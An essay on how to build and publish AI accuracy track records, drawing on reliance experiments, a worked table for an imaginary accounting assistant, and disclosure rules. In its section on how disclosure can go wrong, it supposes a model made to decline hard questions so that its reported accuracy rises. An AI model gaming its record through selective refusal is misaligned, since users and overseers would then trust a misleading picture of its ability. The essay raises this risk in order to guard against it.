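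In one experiment in *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022), 162 students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. They could ask for advice from an algorithm that they knew was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard images. On their own, they were right about 95% of the time on the easy images and barely better than chance on the hard ones.

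Students asked for the algorithm's advice on about 8% of the easy images and 30% to 40% of the hard ones. The higher figure is for students who had practiced on hard images and seen how badly they did. The researchers assigned this practice at random, so the difference is good evidence that knowing one's own weakness increases reliance where it helps. But all the students knew the algorithm's accuracy, so the experiment can't measure the effect of disclosing it.

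Separating easy from hard images can change when a student should rely on an algorithm. If half the images are easy and half are hard, a student who is right on 95% of the easy ones and 53% of the hard ones averages 74%. Based on overall accuracy alone, that student should ignore an algorithm that is right on 70% of both kinds. But the student would average 82.5% by using it only on the hard images.

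Even these students asked for too little help. They were right on 61% of the hard images and would have reached 70% by always following the advice. Showing students summaries of their results did not reliably help. Students who had practiced only on easy images asked for advice on 15% of images if they received summaries and 24% if they didn't. Liang and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have made students focus on improving their own skill.

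They also describe a 1986 experiment with a similar result, in which Arkes and colleagues gave people a simple rule that identified honors students correctly 70% of the time. Some were told that people who try to beat the rule usually do worse. Most still departed from it and scored lower than the rule would have, and they departed from it more when they received feedback. By contrast, Tse, Hanaki and Mao's stock forecasters learned from practice to reject a bad algorithm. Practice seems to help most when it makes the difference in performance between person and machine obvious.

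### What a useful record contains

These experiments suggest that a record should give the AI's accuracy for each kind of task, beside the accuracy of whatever the user would otherwise rely on, such as their own judgment, a colleague or a cheaper tool. Readers can use the number of cases and a margin of error to judge how much weight the figures deserve, and a version and date to identify the system the figures describe.

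A track record also has to include every case. *Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2021) reviews advertisements that feature only customers with unusually good results, for products from weight-loss programs to mutual funds. People who see these advertisements greatly underestimate how unusual the results are. An AI seller who publishes only a few impressive answers encourages the same mistake.

Finally, a record should show how bad the errors are. US rules already require something similar of commodity pools, which trade contracts on goods such as oil and wheat. A pool must disclose its largest monthly loss of the past five years, according to the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations. The eCFR's rules on trading programs require disclosure of the worst fall from a peak to a low point. An investor could not work out either figure from an average return.

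Here is a sample record for an imaginary assistant at an accounting firm. All the numbers are invented.

Staff tested version 4.1 of the assistant from 1 to 30 September 2026 by asking it 512 questions. They wrote down their own answer to each question before seeing the assistant's, and outside accountants scored both without knowing which was which. The accountants could not settle the right answer to 12 questions, so the table covers the other 500. A serious error is one that would cost a client more than $1,000.

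| | Letters to clients | Finding the right tax rule | Unusual calculations | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions scored | 200 | 200 | 100 | 500 |
| Assistant right | 92% | 82% | 61% | 82% |
| 95% interval | 87–95% | 76–87% | 51–70% | 78–85% |
| Staff right on their own | 85% | 74% | 83% | 80% |
| Assistant's serious errors | 1 | 12 | 9 | 22 |
| Staff's serious errors | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

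If the assistant handles the letters and tax rules and the staff do the calculations, 86% of the answers will be right, compared with 82% for the assistant alone and 80% for the staff alone (last column). The 12 unsettled questions make little difference, since the assistant's overall accuracy would be 80% even if it got all of them wrong.

Serious errors make the choice harder for tax rules. Suppose an ordinary error costs $50 to fix and a serious one $2,000. The assistant's 36 errors on tax rules would then cost $25,200 and the staff's 52 errors $10,400, although the assistant is right more often. The assistant made only 12 serious errors and the staff 4, so the firm can't be sure that the assistant really makes more of them. It could still use the assistant for most of these questions and have someone check the answers when a lot of money is at stake.

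A record like this is expensive because staff have to answer every question themselves and someone has to score the results. A small firm might keep one for only a week after each major update, accept less precise estimates, and focus on the tasks where errors would do the most harm.

### Two real disclosures

OpenAI has measured how often AI agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty between January and July 2026. Separate rates for easier and harder tasks are more useful to a researcher than one overall figure, for the same reason that the accounting firm needs results by task.

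A low success rate can be good enough when failures are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and delegating it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. Delegating saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than 11% of the time (20 minutes out of 180). At a 25% success rate, it saves an average of 25 minutes per task. An accountant who can't tell that an answer is wrong until a client is fined would need a much higher success rate.

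A success can also involve human help. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. The trend is harder to interpret than the rates because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they have been giving agents longer and more complex ones. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of that effect, but probably not all.

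The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for screening job applicants or deciding on loans, to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The Act originally applied these duties to most such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

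These instructions go to the organization that uses the system, so a bank would receive the figures but a loan applicant might never see them. The Act doesn't require a comparison with the people whose work the system does. A bank may read that a system is 85% accurate without learning whether its own loan officers are 80% or 90% accurate. The high-risk rules don't cover most everyday questions to a chatbot.

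Erlei and colleagues recommend showing accuracy information next to the AI's advice rather than in a separate document. They did not compare the two, but their participants could see the scores when they chose, and used them.

### What an assistant can tell users about itself

An assistant can also say in its answers how reliable it is. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, has included honesty and transparency among its five main values since October 2026. These are sensible aims, but users also need to know how well a model achieves them.

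Suppose the accounting assistant marks 100 of its 500 answers as uncertain, and 50 of its 91 errors are among them. The marked answers are right 50% of the time and the others about 90%. Staff who checked only the marked answers would review a fifth of the work and find more than half the errors. Marking all 500 answers as uncertain would, like a confidence score that never varies, give staff no way to choose which ones to check.

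The assistant's developer or the firm should therefore test these expressions of doubt and publish the results with the rest of the record. A model's impression of its own accuracy is not a track record, so when a user asks how reliable it is, the model should ideally cite a test on similar questions, with the version and date. If it has no access to such a test, it should say that it has no figure. For one of the unusual calculations, the accounting assistant could add that it got 61% of such questions right in September, compared with 83% for the staff, and suggest asking a colleague.

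Tone also matters, because Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues found that detailed, moderately confident answers were the most persuasive. If a model is equally fluent when it is right and when it is wrong, the impression its writing makes may weaken the effect of a stated confidence level.

### How disclosure can go wrong

People may ignore disclosures. Green reviewed 18 experiments on compulsory disclaimers in advertising and found that the disclaimers increased confusion in all of them. They were useless or harmful in the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions. This is a good reason not to add more general warnings to chatbots. It is a weaker argument against publishing accuracy figures, which changed people's choices in experiments by Erlei and colleagues and by Bhattacharya and colleagues, though the results suggest that people don't use the figures enough.

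Sellers may also game the record. Erlei and colleagues mention that public report cards for health care changed how providers behaved but also encouraged some to avoid riskier patients. An AI developer could similarly make its model decline hard questions. If the accounting assistant refused all the unusual calculations, its accuracy would rise from 82% to 87%, though none of its answers would have improved. These refusals would help the firm, whose staff are better at calculations, but a record that left them out would make the assistant look more capable than it is. The record should therefore include how many questions the assistant declined and what kind they were.

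In another article, Taha argues that regulators should often go further than disclaimers and forbid sellers from highlighting a feature that buyers have a false belief about. The case is strong for a fund's recent returns, which predict very little. But a ban on advertising an AI's accuracy would remove useful information as well as misleading information. A narrower rule could forbid sellers from advertising a best result unless they show the full record just as prominently.

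Better records could encourage performance chasing. Suppose two equally accurate AIs each answer 100 new questions a month, and a company always uses the one that scored higher in the latest month. The company will switch about every second month and gain no accuracy. Fund investors followed Morningstar's star ratings just as closely after Morningstar changed how it calculated them, so many users would probably follow a monthly score without asking what the difference between the AIs' scores meant.

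Publishers can make this less likely by adding up all results since a version's release instead of featuring the latest month. They can also list two systems as tied when the evidence doesn't show which is better. A company using such a record could decide in advance how large a lead would justify the cost of switching.
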